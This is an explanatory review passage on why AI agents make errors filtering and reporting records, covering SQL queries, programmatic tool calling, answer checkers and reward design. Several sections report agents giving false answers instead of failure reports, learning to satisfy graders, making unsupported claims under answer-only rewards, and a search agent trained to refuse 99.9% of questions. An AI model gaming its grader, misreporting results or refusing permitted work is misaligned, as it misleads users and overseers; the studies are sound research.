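p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% sure. Sethi and colleagues note that existing benchmarks for tool use give a false answer and an honest failure report the same score, since neither contains the requested value. Training on such scores would not reward a model for reporting the failure honestly instead of giving a false answer.

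It is harder to show that this happens in practice. Mythos 5 attempted more answers and invented more missing material, which is consistent with the argument, but Anthropic did not test the cause by varying the reward. Adding a single instruction also had a large effect, which suggests that the models can usually recognize a failed result. Training may have made them less inclined to report it unless prompted to.

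Developers can deal with unclear messages without retraining the model. The software between the tool and the model could check each result and replace a blank, redacted or garbled value with an explicit error. Sethi and colleagues propose this but have not tested it. The check would not catch an outdated price in the correct format unless the record also included a date.

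## Does moving the filtering and arithmetic into code or a database solve it?

Models make many of their mistakes with records because they filter, count and add while generating text. A developer can instead have the model write the user's conditions once, as a database query or a short program, which is then run on every record. This removes most of the errors that models make when going through a list. It does not correct a condition that the model misunderstood, and the model usually still writes the final answer.

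### The Springfield request as a query

SQL is the standard language for querying databases. If the rentals were in a database table, the agent could send this query:

```sql
SELECT id, 7 * price + fee AS total
FROM rentals
WHERE city = 'Springfield'
  AND state = 'Illinois'
  AND bedrooms = 2
  AND free_from <= '2026-06-10'
  AND free_to >= '2026-06-17'
  AND 7 * price + fee <= 1000;
```

The database returns A at $970 and E at $880. It tests every row and reads each value from that row's own column, so it cannot give B the state of a neighbouring record. AND requires every condition to hold, so a rental that meets only five of the six is excluded.

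With a query, the chance of a filtering error also no longer grows with the length of the list. An agent that checks 60 records against three conditions by reading, with 99% accuracy on each check, gets all 180 checks right only 16% of the time. If it instead writes a query and has a 99% chance of getting each condition right, the whole query is right 97% of the time (0.99³), whether the table has 60 rows or 60,000.

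This short query still has two weak points. One is that the model calculated the number 7 itself. If it had counted eight nights, the database would have wrongly dropped A. The model can avoid this by giving the database both dates to subtract. In PostgreSQL, a database system, `DATE '2026-06-17' - DATE '2026-06-10'` equals 7.

Missing data is the other weak point. If A's fee is blank, SQL treats the total as unknown, and an unknown total does not pass the test "at most 1,000", so the database drops A without a warning. The model could write the query to count a blank fee as zero, but the query would then report a total of $910, which the records don't support.

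### Computed figures compared with reading

In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a computed figure helps. They took 174 lists of records, 1,000 to 4 million tokens long, from the OOLONG benchmark and chose one task for each. To choose between two answers, the model needed a figure from the list, such as the number of different users in a category. For example, the correct answer might be "Handle Immediately" if more than 100 users had reported an error and "Continue Monitoring" otherwise.

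In one condition the model read the records. In the other, a program computed the figure and gave it to the model.

| Tasks | How the model got the figure | Qwen 3.6 (35B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 174 | Read the records and answered directly | 28.7% | 43.1% |
| All 174 | Received a computed figure | 92.0% | 99.4% |
| The 94 that fit the context limit | Read the records, using the best of three prompts | 57.4% | 79.8% |
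| The 94 that fit the context limit | Received a computed figure | 96.8% | 100% |

The results for all 174 tasks exaggerate the difference in accuracy, because 80 lists were too long for the models to read and were counted as failures. On the 94 shorter lists, which allow a fairer comparison, computing still improved accuracy a great deal, and Qwen's 57.4% was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

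The program had an advantage because it took users and categories from the dataset's own labels and never had to interpret free text. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap of 20 to 39 points, since in earlier tests by Bertsch and colleagues, adding such labels to the text raised OOLONG scores by at most 10.9 points.

The computed figures were mostly estimates. The program used HyperLogLog, a method for counting different items in a small, fixed amount of memory. It converts each user's ID into a position and a score, and keeps only the highest score at each of m positions. The same ID always gives the same position and score, so repeated records change nothing, and the pattern of high scores indicates roughly how many different IDs there were. The typical relative error is

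1.04 / √m

which is 2.3% for the 2,048 positions in this experiment.

On a larger set of 3,969 tasks from the same lists, replacing the estimates with exact figures raised accuracy from 89.0% to 93.0% for Qwen and from 99.2% to 100% for Gemma. Qwen still chose wrongly in 7% of tasks even with the exact figures.

Song and colleagues also had both models write complete Python programs for 1,200 of these tasks, and both scored 100%. Qwen wrote about 1,260 tokens per task this way, compared with about two when it was given an estimate and only had to choose. The extra working may have helped, or the programs may have compared the figure with the limit. Either way, the result supports giving the program as much of the task as possible, including that final comparison.

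### Working through a long input in code

In that experiment the records already had labels. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, tested a more general method that also works on unlabelled text:

1. Software stores the whole input as a variable in a Python environment.
2. The model sees only basic information about the input, such as its length and a short extract from the beginning.
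3. The model writes code that examines the input, splits it up and, where necessary, sends pieces to another model call.
4. The code keeps the results in variables, and the model sees a shortened printout.
5. The model writes more code until it has an answer. It can return the contents of a variable without retyping them.

The team tested GPT-5 on 50 OOLONG questions, each about a 131,000-token text. They also wrote 20 harder questions, called OOLONG-Pairs, that require comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a 32,000-token text.

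| What GPT-5 could do | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the whole text | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Write code, with no further model calls | 36.0% | 43.9% |
| Write code that calls a model on pieces of the text | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, with up to three levels of calls | 58.0% | 76.0% |

Code without model calls may have done worse than reading on the ordinary OOLONG questions because those questions require sorting each entry by meaning. Zhang and colleagues describe runs in which another model, Qwen3-Coder, had to fall back on keywords because it could not call a model. The eight-point drop could also be chance, since there were 50 questions, but the gain on OOLONG-Pairs is much too large to be chance.

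Access to a code tool was not enough by itself. An agent that could write code and call other models, but had the full text in its context window, scored 40.0% on OOLONG and 28.4% on OOLONG-Pairs. If the records exist only as text in the model's context, the model has to copy them into a program before the program can process them.

The benefit also depends on how well the model writes code. One level of calls raised Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score from 36.0% to 48.0%, but two and three levels lowered it to 26.0% and 32.0%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to frequent syntax errors, which spread when the model called further copies of the whole system. GPT-5's average cost per OOLONG question rose from $0.14 to $0.43 with one level of calls. A score of 58% is still poor for a user who needs a correct count.

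### Conditions that SQL cannot express

If a user wants a quiet rental but the database has no column for noise, a model has to judge the owner's description of each rental. The database can still limit how many descriptions the model reads. After the Springfield query, only A and E are left.

The model can judge the remaining rows all together or one at a time. Su, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators*, compared the two methods on conditions that need outside knowledge or interpretation, such as whether a restaurant is in the San Francisco Bay Area. The tables the models processed had 139 rows on average.

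| Model | F1, all rows together | F1, one row at a time | Cost, together | Cost, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.945 | 0.940 | $0.005 | $0.025 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.917 | 0.932 | $0.004 | $0.026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.846 | 0.937 | $0.009 | $0.078 |

Judging rows separately made little difference for GPT-5 but helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 considerably, at almost nine times the cost. It helped only when the prompt told the model to reason before answering. Without that instruction, Claude scored 0.722 when judging rows separately and 0.807 when judging them all together.

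Judging each row separately is safer for long tables. Su and colleagues gave GPT-5 a football database with more than 10,000 players and asked which were born after the fall of the Berlin Wall. They knew the correct result because a simple date condition in SQL answers the question. With all rows in one prompt, GPT-5 did well on fewer than 100 rows, but somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 its output became malformed, although the prompt was far below its context limit. With one row per prompt, it made no errors until it reached the 30-minute time limit. They suggest batches of about 50 rows as a compromise.

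Some conditions require comparing records, and judging each one separately works badly for those. When GPT-5 gave each record its own score from 0 to 100 and a program sorted the scores, this found 77.6% of the records that belonged at the top. Ranking all the records in one prompt found 94.1%. Models often gave many records nearly the same score, so the order among them was arbitrary. An agent should therefore judge rentals one at a time to find the quiet ones, but compare them together to find the quietest.

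### How Anthropic and OpenAI let agents call tools from code

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* describes an alternative to placing every tool result in the context window, in which the model writes a Python program that calls the tools. The program pauses at each call, receives the result, and continues. Only its final output goes to the model. In the Springfield example, the program could search the listings, apply the six conditions and print two lines, so listings B, C, D and F would never enter the context window.

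OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a similar system that uses JavaScript. OpenAI recommends it when the steps are predictable and code can return a smaller, structured result, and recommends ordinary tool calls when each result needs fresh judgment by the model or the answer has to preserve citations. A program that returns only a total removes the link between the total and the records behind it, so the program should also return the record IDs.

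Both companies present the method partly as a way to save tokens, and in Anthropic's tests it did not always improve accuracy. On a project-management benchmark with 75 tools, it reduced billed input by about 38% and left accuracy unchanged. On tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark, scores also stayed the same, and costs rose by about 8%. Agents there make only one or two calls at a time, so a program has little to filter.

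Accuracy did improve on web searches. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) reports tests in which Claude wrote code to discard irrelevant parts of search results before reading them:

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary search | Search filtered by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (one answer that is hard to find) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
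| BrowseComp | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepsearchQA (many correct answers, F1) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6% | 59.4% |
| DeepsearchQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.8% | 77.3% |

Code calls newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool by default. Of the two benchmarks, DeepsearchQA is closer to a rental search, since the agent has to return a complete list. But neither benchmark separates the effect of using the results better from the effect of searching better. An agent with less irrelevant text in its context window has more room for further searches, which could explain part of the gain.

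### Queries that run and give the wrong answer

A database applies a wrong condition as reliably as a right one. Small mistakes in the Springfield query would have these effects:

| Mistake in the query | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepts any free period that overlaps with the stay | A, C and E |
| Leaves out the fee | A, D and E, with totals that are too low for all three |
| Uses "IL" when the database has "Illinois" | No rentals |

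All three queries run without an error message. A model that sees only an empty result may conclude that nothing is available, though it might have noticed that the state column contains full names if it had read the listings. *SGR-Bench*, the test on public data sites, found the same kind of problem when agents reached the right site but then set the wrong filters.

Yoon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *HybridResearcher*, measured how often such errors occur on much harder questions. They trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to combine web search with database queries. In 40 of the test questions, the model had to identify something on the web and then use it in a query. One example describes French Guiana through clues and asks where it ranks by GDP per capita among French overseas departments.

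The model tried each question eight times, or 320 runs in total. After the last stage of training, it answered correctly in 31.6% of runs. In 33.1%, it used the wrong person, place or thing, such as Chad instead of Sudan. In another 31.3%, it used the right one but wrote an incorrect query.

That 31.3% is a share of all 320 runs. If the correct runs also identified the right entity, as they almost certainly did, the model identified it in about 63% of runs and wrote a wrong query in half of those. At most 4.1% of runs ended with a query that failed to execute, so the database's error messages would have revealed few of the mistakes. Yoon and colleagues describe one wrong answer in which the model had to report on a single Belgian fort. It calculated the averages and the ranking correctly but left out the last filter and returned five forts.

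These rates come from a very small model and deliberately hard questions, so an agent should do much better on a single table with six plain conditions. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger model, still averaged only 30.3% on the same 40 questions, although the researchers did not sort its errors by cause.

Planning several steps is even harder. Su and colleagues tested systems on 60 questions that each required two or three model-based operations, such as filtering restaurants by area and then ranking them by taste. Systems that planned their own queries answered fewer than 15% correctly. GPT-5 answered 86.67% correctly when given plans written by experts and the best method for each operation. The researchers attributed all eight remaining errors to the model's judgments about the data.

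The comparison between those two results is partly unfair to automatic planning, because two of the three self-planning systems could not combine tables, which 40 of the questions required. The third, SUQL, could handle three-quarters of the questions but answered at most 13.3% correctly. With GPT-5, about two-thirds of its failures came from faulty plans.

A model is unlikely to detect a wrong figure from a program. Song and colleagues replaced the computed figures with false ones that implied the opposite choice. Qwen followed the false figure in 92.8% of tasks and Gemma in all of them. A query does put the agent's interpretation in writing, so a reviewer can spot a missing fee much more easily in a few lines of SQL than in 60 separate judgments the agent makes while reading.

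### Tools that cannot run the query

An agent that searches a travel site usually can't send SQL to the site's database. It can only fill in the arguments the search tool accepts, such as a town, dates and a maximum nightly price. If the tool has no argument for the total cost including fees, the agent has to calculate it from the results. A program can do that reliably, but only for the records it receives, so its counts will still be too low if the list stops early. If the tool offers further pages, the program can fetch them all before it counts.

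Some tools also can't be called from code. Anthropic's system excludes those Claude uses to operate a browser or a computer and those connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside services. An agent that reads rental listings through the browser tool therefore gets them in its context window and has to filter them there or copy them into a program.

### Which errors a query removes

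A model can still give a wrong answer when it writes up a correct query result. In an example from Anthropic's guide, code returns a company's top five customers with the revenue from each, and Claude then tells the user that the five generated $167,500 in total. The sum is right, but it is not in the program's output, so the model did the addition itself, although the program could have printed the total too.

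The table applies this to the six types of error defined at the start, assuming the query is correct and the database holds complete records.

| Error | Does a correct query prevent it? | How it can still occur |
|---|---|---|
| Item that fails the test | Yes, if the database has a field for every condition | The model misjudges free text, such as whether a rental is quiet |
| Omitted item | Yes, in the query result | The model leaves a row out of its answer |
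| Invented item | Yes, in the query result | The model adds an item when it writes the answer |
| Wrong field value | Only in the query result | The model miscopies a name, date or price |
| Wrong total | Yes, if the query computes it | The model does a further calculation in its answer |
| False "nothing found" | Yes | The model ignores or misreports the result |

A query therefore helps most with satisfying constraints and calculating totals. It helps less with copied values, because a model can misstate a price from a query result just as it can misstate one from a listing. Having the program insert the records into the answer would prevent that, and the model would write only the surrounding text.

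The two assumptions matter most when the agent wrongly reports that nothing was found. One misspelled state in a query is enough to return an empty list, whereas a model reading the six listings would have to wrongly reject both A and E to report one.

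## Can agents be made to check an answer before giving it?

Even after a correct query, a model can miscopy a price or leave out a rental when it writes the answer. A developer can use software to insert the retrieved values into the answer, test a draft before the user sees it, or train the model to rely on what it retrieved. Inserting values can prevent a misquoted price, but the model can still choose a rental in the wrong state. Testing drafts can catch both errors and raised accuracy in a trial on property listings, but agents often fail to fix the errors they find. Training can reduce unsupported claims, although a badly designed reward can teach a model to refuse almost every question.

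### Letting software fill in the values

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, had models write the name of a field instead of its value. For Springfield, the method would work like this:

1. The model receives the records with named fields, such as `A.price` and `A.fee`.
2. It writes "Rental A costs `7 * A.price + A.fee` for the week."
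3. A program calculates the expression and prints "$970" in its place.
4. The user can point at the number to see which fields it came from.

A model that names a field instead of typing the price cannot miscopy the price, but it can still name the wrong field. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 summarized basketball games from match statistics, more than 99.5% of their references pointed to the right field. A simpler program that searched the finished text for matching numbers picked the right field less than half the time, because the same number often appears in several fields.

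Writing references made some answers worse. On 32 finance questions, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers when it wrote normally and 21 when it wrote references. GPT-4 dropped from 30 to 28. The drop is probably smaller for current models. In at most 4% of the biographies and game summaries, a model named a field that did not exist, and the program printed "undefined".

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also asked 60 people to look for mistakes in game summaries. In the faulty summaries, the researchers had swapped one reference for another with a similar value. People found the mistakes equally often with and without links to the data, but the links made them 20% faster.

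*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) puts the check in the software that displays the answer. The model tags each number with the ID of a retrieved value, and the software compares the two. The software marks numbers that match, puts a warning on those that don't, and shows untagged numbers without a mark. The model cannot produce a mark by writing "verified" in its answer. The developer chooses how strict the comparison is. If the rule allows rounding to whole numbers, for example, a growth rate of 5.7% can appear as 6% and still get the mark.

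The tag covers only the number, so if the model writes "E costs $130 a night" and tags the number with A's price, the comparison succeeds even though the sentence is false. The method also depends on the model tagging its numbers.

Values that take several steps to compute need more explanation. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, store each result in a table with the steps that produced it. In their example, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of mobile shoppers from South Africa left a website between filling a cart and starting checkout. Pointing at the number shows that 67.3% of these visitors added an item and 36% reached checkout. The difference is 31.3% of all these visitors but 46.5% of those who had filled a cart, and the chatbot's sentence doesn't make clear which group the percentage refers to.

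Law and colleagues ran two experiments with 90 participants each. People rated correct claims as more accurate with these links than with no explanation, and false claims as less accurate with the links than with program code or no explanation. These results are more encouraging than those of the basketball study, though the experiments measured how accurate the claims seemed, not how many errors people found.

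None of these systems would stop an agent from recommending B. The model could write `B.city`, `B.state` and `B.total`, and the program would correctly print "Springfield, Missouri, $770". The user would at least see the wrong state, unless the model typed "Illinois" as ordinary text. A stricter design would let the model choose only the record IDs, and software would display a standard card for each rental with its location, dates and full price. That would also help the flight-booking agent described earlier, which had to retype its table at every turn.

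### Testing each item before the user sees it

A checker looks up each record in the draft and tests it against the user's conditions. If the draft offers A and D, the checker reports that D costs $1,015, over the $1,000 limit, and the model removes D. To detect that E is missing, the checker has to test all six records, including those not in the draft.

A checker written in code works much like a database query, and it fails in the same way when the model gets a condition wrong. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) gives the example of a user who needs a vehicle for at least six passengers. The model records the requirement correctly but sets the minimum to five when it turns this into a constraint. A checker that used this constraint would approve a five-seat car. The paper's prototype catches the mistake by comparing the constraint with the recorded requirement, without having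 to decide which car is best.

Checkers also raise false alarms. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), which tests an agent's commands before they run, found that all the false alarms came from tests that compared a command with an incomplete reference, and none from exact tests. In a rental search, comparing the state field with "Illinois" is an exact test if both use the same spelling, but deciding from a description whether a flat is quiet is not an exact test.

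The benchmark *MultiVerse* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often such checks are wrong. Code that tested the final state of the agent's work wrongly rejected an estimated 2.1% of attempts before the researchers corrected it. For the agent's final message to the user, a model judge's majority vote agreed with the final assessment 92% of the time. The judge had a human-written reference answer to compare the message with.

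### A trial on 5,000 property listings

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HabitatAgent*, tested a checker on the kind of data that matters most here. They built an assistant for home buyers and gave it 300 questions from 100 real consultations on a Beijing housing platform, with a database of 5,000 listings. The checker scores each draft on its facts and on whether it names the right properties. The repair depends on the fault:

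- If the draft mentions a property that the search results do not support, the system searches for that property.
- If a price or another fact contradicts the records, the system corrects only that statement.
- If the results cannot meet all the conditions together, the system relaxes the least important search threshold and tries again.

An answer counted as correct only if it met every constraint, agreed with the retrieved records and named the right properties. The last column shows the time within which 95% of answers arrived.

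| System | Correct answers | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Search and ranking, with no checker | 75% | 380 ms |
| Detects an error and rewrites the whole answer | 78% | 680 ms |
| Detects an error and refuses to answer | 80% | 520 ms |
| HabitatAgent without its checks | 85% | not given |
| HabitatAgent without targeted repairs | 87% | not given |
| HabitatAgent | 95% | 720 ms |

The checks add a modest delay, but without them the system would have got about 45 of the 300 questions wrong instead of 15. The search made an even bigger difference. The system sends questions about relations between places, such as being near a certain subway line, to a slower search that can test those relations. When Yang and colleagues removed the component that decides when to do this, accuracy fell to 75%. The checker concentrates on facts and names, so meeting the user's conditions depends mostly on the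 search.

The third type of repair could introduce errors of its own. For example, if the system relaxed an $800 budget in Springfield by 10%, it would find E at $880. E is a useful suggestion only if the agent tells the user that it is over budget.

These results need confirmation from other researchers. The lead author is chief technology officer of the housing company Fangdongdong, and the data are private. The study also does not report how often the checker rejected good drafts.

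### Finding an error and repairing it

A checker improves the answer only if the agent can act on its report. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, s the share of wrong drafts that the checker detects, and ρ the share of detected errors that the agent repairs. Let f be the share of correct drafts that the checker flags by mistake, and h the share of those that the agent then spoils. After one round of checking,

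final error rate = e(1 − sρ) + (1 − e)fh

Suppose 20% of drafts are wrong. The checker detects 80% of these, and the agent repairs half of the ones detected, which leaves 12% of all drafts wrong. The checker also flags 10% of the correct drafts, and the agent introduces errors into a quarter of those, which adds another 2%. The error rate therefore falls from 20% to 14%, a reduction of less than a third, even though the checker detects 80% of the errors.

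*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that do technical work through a computer's command line. The agents almost always checked their work, and the errors they reported were usually real. However, they missed many errors and repaired only about half of those they detected. Even so, accuracy rose by 25.4 points on average between the first attempt and the final one. These agents can often run a program to see whether it works. An agent that recommends rentals has no equivalent test unless a developer provides one.

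A precise error report makes an answer easier to correct. The labels in Ivanov and colleagues' dataset mark only the wrong value in an answer, so a system could change "$90" to "$120" without rewriting the rest. An omission leaves no wrong text to mark, so a system that corrects only marked words will never add E to the list. *Contract2Plan* (2026), a design for purchasing software, retrieves the evidence again only for disputed fields. If the terms of a contract remain unclear, it asks the user a specific question.

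When each check takes time or money, the agent also has to choose what to check. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) tested 16 models that had inherited notes from earlier work and could verify only some of them. One note contained an outdated limit on the most tempting option. Most models followed that note without checking it, even though the current record contradicted it. Requiring them to use one of their checks on that note removed most of the resulting errors. An agent that can open only a few listings should likewise start with the conditions most likely to change its recommendation.

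### When the wrong answer is already in the conversation

An agent that revises a draft usually has the rejected answer in its context window, and that can influence the next attempt. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested this with four open-weight models and 709 questions from *BrowseComp-Plus*. They first asked each model the questions without any documents and kept its wrong answers. They then put each wrong answer back into the conversation along with passages that contained the correct one, so the models did no searching.

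The table shows how often the models answered correctly with these passages.

| Model | No earlier answer | Assistant had stated the wrong answer confidently | User insisted on the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5 (35B) | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (30B) | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Three of the four models almost always abandoned their own wrong answer when they had the evidence. Nemotron repeated its wrong answer in 27.5% of cases after a confident statement, and in 49.1% when the user insisted. When the user insisted, gpt-oss seldom agreed, but it more often said that it could not determine the answer. Some of these responses may have been refusals to confirm the claim, since the user's message asked the model to confirm it.

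In a second experiment, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron ran their own searches, with and without the earlier wrong answer. Pagadala and colleagues compared four conditions: an ordinary search, a search with the page containing the answer at the top of the first results, an unhelpful passage placed directly in the context, and a decisive passage placed there. The experiment used only 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron.

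When the right page was placed first in the search results, the agents opened a decisive source in only 36 to 46% of runs. Placing the decisive passage in the context raised accuracy over ordinary search by 57.1 percentage points for Qwen3.5 and 26.0 points for Nemotron. With that passage in the context, Qwen3.5 answered 23 of 25 questions correctly when the earlier wrong answer was left out and 21 when it was included.

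Nemotron got only 12 and 9 out of 26 right, mostly because it often gave no answer. In 19 of 51 runs, it kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned nothing, although it had the decisive passage from the start. When it gave a readable answer, it was right in 21 of 26 cases.

A checker should therefore send back the relevant record along with its objection, and the agent needs a rule for when to stop. Leaving the rejected draft out of the context might also help a model like Nemotron, though the study did not test this. The wrong answers in the study came from the models' memory, and a model may respond differently to a draft based on misread records.

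### Summaries that separate facts

A checker also needs the original records, but agents on long tasks often replace them with a running summary to save space. *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can go wrong. In its system, one language model alternates between a planner role, in which it reads the summary and chooses the next search, and a synthesizer role, in which it reads the new results and rewrites the summary. Everything else drops out of the context.

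When researchers ran two strong models in an ordinary loop on hard web-search questions, at least 59% of runs filled a 64,000-token context window before producing an answer. With summaries, fewer than 5% ran out of space.

Wu and colleagues read a sample of the wrong answers and found two recurring faults. Some summaries kept two correct facts but left out the relation between them. In others, the agent accepted a false claim from a source that looked authoritative, then interpreted later evidence to fit it. The researchers give no counts, so it is unclear how common either fault is.

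In Springfield, a summary might read "A and E qualify; nightly prices $130 and $120; fees $40 and $60." Every number comes from the records, but the fees are in the wrong order. The agent would then report $950 for A and $900 for E. Both totals are wrong but within budget, and a checker that read only the summary would approve them. Keeping the record ID next to each value would avoid the problem.

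Wu and colleagues also tried a simple check before the agent gave its answer. If the answer did not address the question, they let the agent try that step once more. Accuracy rose from 37% to 46% on one set of 100 questions, and by 5.2 and 6.3 points on two others, although the check does not catch answers that address the question but are false.

### Rewarding evidence as well as correct answers

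In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that earned the most reward. Developers often reward search agents only for a correct final answer. *MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows how this can encourage unsupported claims. In its example, an agent recommends the right heart drug but says it reduces cardiovascular events by 38%, when the trial found 14%. The agent would get full marks if it were rewarded only for the recommendation.

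They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search medical sources and cite evidence for each claim. Leaving out smaller terms, their reward is

reward = correct × supported + λ × support score

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. "Supported" is 1 only if the cited evidence backs every claim, according to a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. One unsupported claim therefore cancels the credit for a correct answer. The support score adds a bonus for stronger evidence and a penalty if any claim fails.

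| Training | Correct answers | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of good examples | 69.6% | 16.5% |
| Followed by rewards for correct answers | 74.6% | 31.8% |
| Followed by rewards for correct, supported answers | 75.1% | 4.7% |

Rewarding agents only for correct answers nearly doubled the share of unsupported claims. The combined reward sharply reduced that share without lowering accuracy. The multiplication in the formula matters because it denies unsupported answers credit for being correct. When Chen and colleagues allowed that credit but kept the bonus, 12.8% of claims were unsupported.

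Two other papers support the same conclusion. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that rewarding only the final answer made small models' reasoning less faithful, even when the answer was correct. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) added rewards for using retrieved information and for drawing the answer from the reasoning. Their model improved by about 14% on the first and 7.7% on the second, and its answers also became more accurate.

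A model can learn to satisfy the grader without using the evidence better, for instance by citing many passages for each claim so that one might pass. Chen and colleagues discouraged this with a small penalty for each search. They also used a different model for the final evaluation than for the rewards, so the 4.7% does not come from the grader that the agent trained against. The model trained with the combined reward evidently relied more on the retrieved text than the model trained on correct answers alone. When they replaced that text with irrelevant material, the first model's accuracy fell by 17 points and the second's by only 5.

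The weight given to such rewards also matters. *IterSynth* used a model to judge each step of a search and added the judge's score to the reward for a correct answer. The average result on five benchmarks was 46.6% with a low weight on the judge's score, 50.7% with a medium weight and 49.0% with a high one. Wu and colleagues suggest that too high a weight favours steps that score well with the judge over finishing the task, although the drop from medium to high is small. The judge cost an estimated $192 for the whole training run.

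### Learning to refuse too often

An agent can also avoid unsupported claims by not answering. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested a search agent that received 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one and r points for saying it lacked enough information. In theory, the agent should refuse only when its chance of being right is below r. With r = 0.05, an agent with no earlier training in search ended up refusing 99.9% of the questions. Refusing is much easier to learn than how to search in several steps, and early in training the agent probably scored few points by trying to answer.

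Zhang and colleagues then made the reward depend on the question. They measured the share p of attempts that the model got right before this training, with a minimum of 5%, and set

reward for refusing = 1 − p^γ

where γ controls how strongly the reward favours trying. With γ = 0.2, refusing earns about 0.13 points on a question the model gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it almost never gets right. The reward falls further if the model starts refusing more often than expected.

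For an agent that had already learned to search from examples, the results per 100 questions were roughly as follows:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for refusing | 55 | 44 | 1 |
| Fixed reward of 0.2 | 49 | 27 | 24 |
| Reward that depends on the question | 53 | 28 | 19 |

The adjusted reward avoided about 16 wrong answers but lost two right ones, which is a good tradeoff for most users. In a rental search, though, "not enough information" and "no rentals match" are different answers, and the second is false if A and E are in the results.

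### Training a small model to search every time

In *Search, Do not Guess*, Liu and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no grader during training. They trained a small model to imitate a large one. The large model sometimes answered from memory, so they kept only the runs in which it had looked up its facts. The scores measure how much the answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer.

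| Model | HotpotQA | Bamboogle | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 42.3 | 50.6 | 3.2 |
| Small model, trained on all successful runs | 47.9 | 53.2 | 10.1 |
| Small model, trained on runs that always searched | 57.6 | 70.6 | 10.0 |
| Large model | 60.3 | 73.1 | 21.0 |

On HotpotQA and Bamboogle, two sets of questions that require linking facts, the small model performed nearly as well as one almost 20 times its size. On the much harder questions in *BrowseComp-Plus*, removing the examples from memory made no difference. Models trained to search every time also coped better with failed searches. When Liu and colleagues replaced 10% of the search results with failures, these models' scores fell by about two points instead of 12.

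These scores do not show whether each answer followed from the retrieved text. The method also assumes that the text is reliable.

### Which remedy suits which error

The table applies the three remedies to the six types of error in the Springfield example. The entries for training are the least certain because the experiments used medical and general-knowledge questions.

| Error | Software fills in the values | A checker tests the draft | Training rewards supported claims |
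|---|---|---|---|
| Item that fails the test | No | Yes, if it has the right conditions | Not unless the reward includes the conditions |
| Omitted item | No | Only if it tests every record | Possibly |
| Invented item | Yes, because its ID does not exist | Yes | Probably |
| Wrong field value | Yes, if the model names the right field | Yes | Probably |
| Wrong total | Yes, if the model writes the right formula | Yes, if it recalculates the total | Possibly |
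| False "nothing found" | No | Only if it tests every record | Unclear, and a reward for refusing could make it worse |

A result from *MedAgent-R1* suggests that agents might be made to check an answer for omissions before giving it. Doctors listed the evidence that a good answer to each question should include, and the score for covering that evidence rose from 65.1 to 82.6 with the combined reward.

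Of the systems described here, only HabitatAgent was tested on property listings. The studies of values filled in by software used sports statistics, company data and website visits. To apply the medical reward to rentals, a developer would have to add a check that the listing meets the user's conditions, because the reward counts an accurate description of B as supported even if B doesn't meet them.
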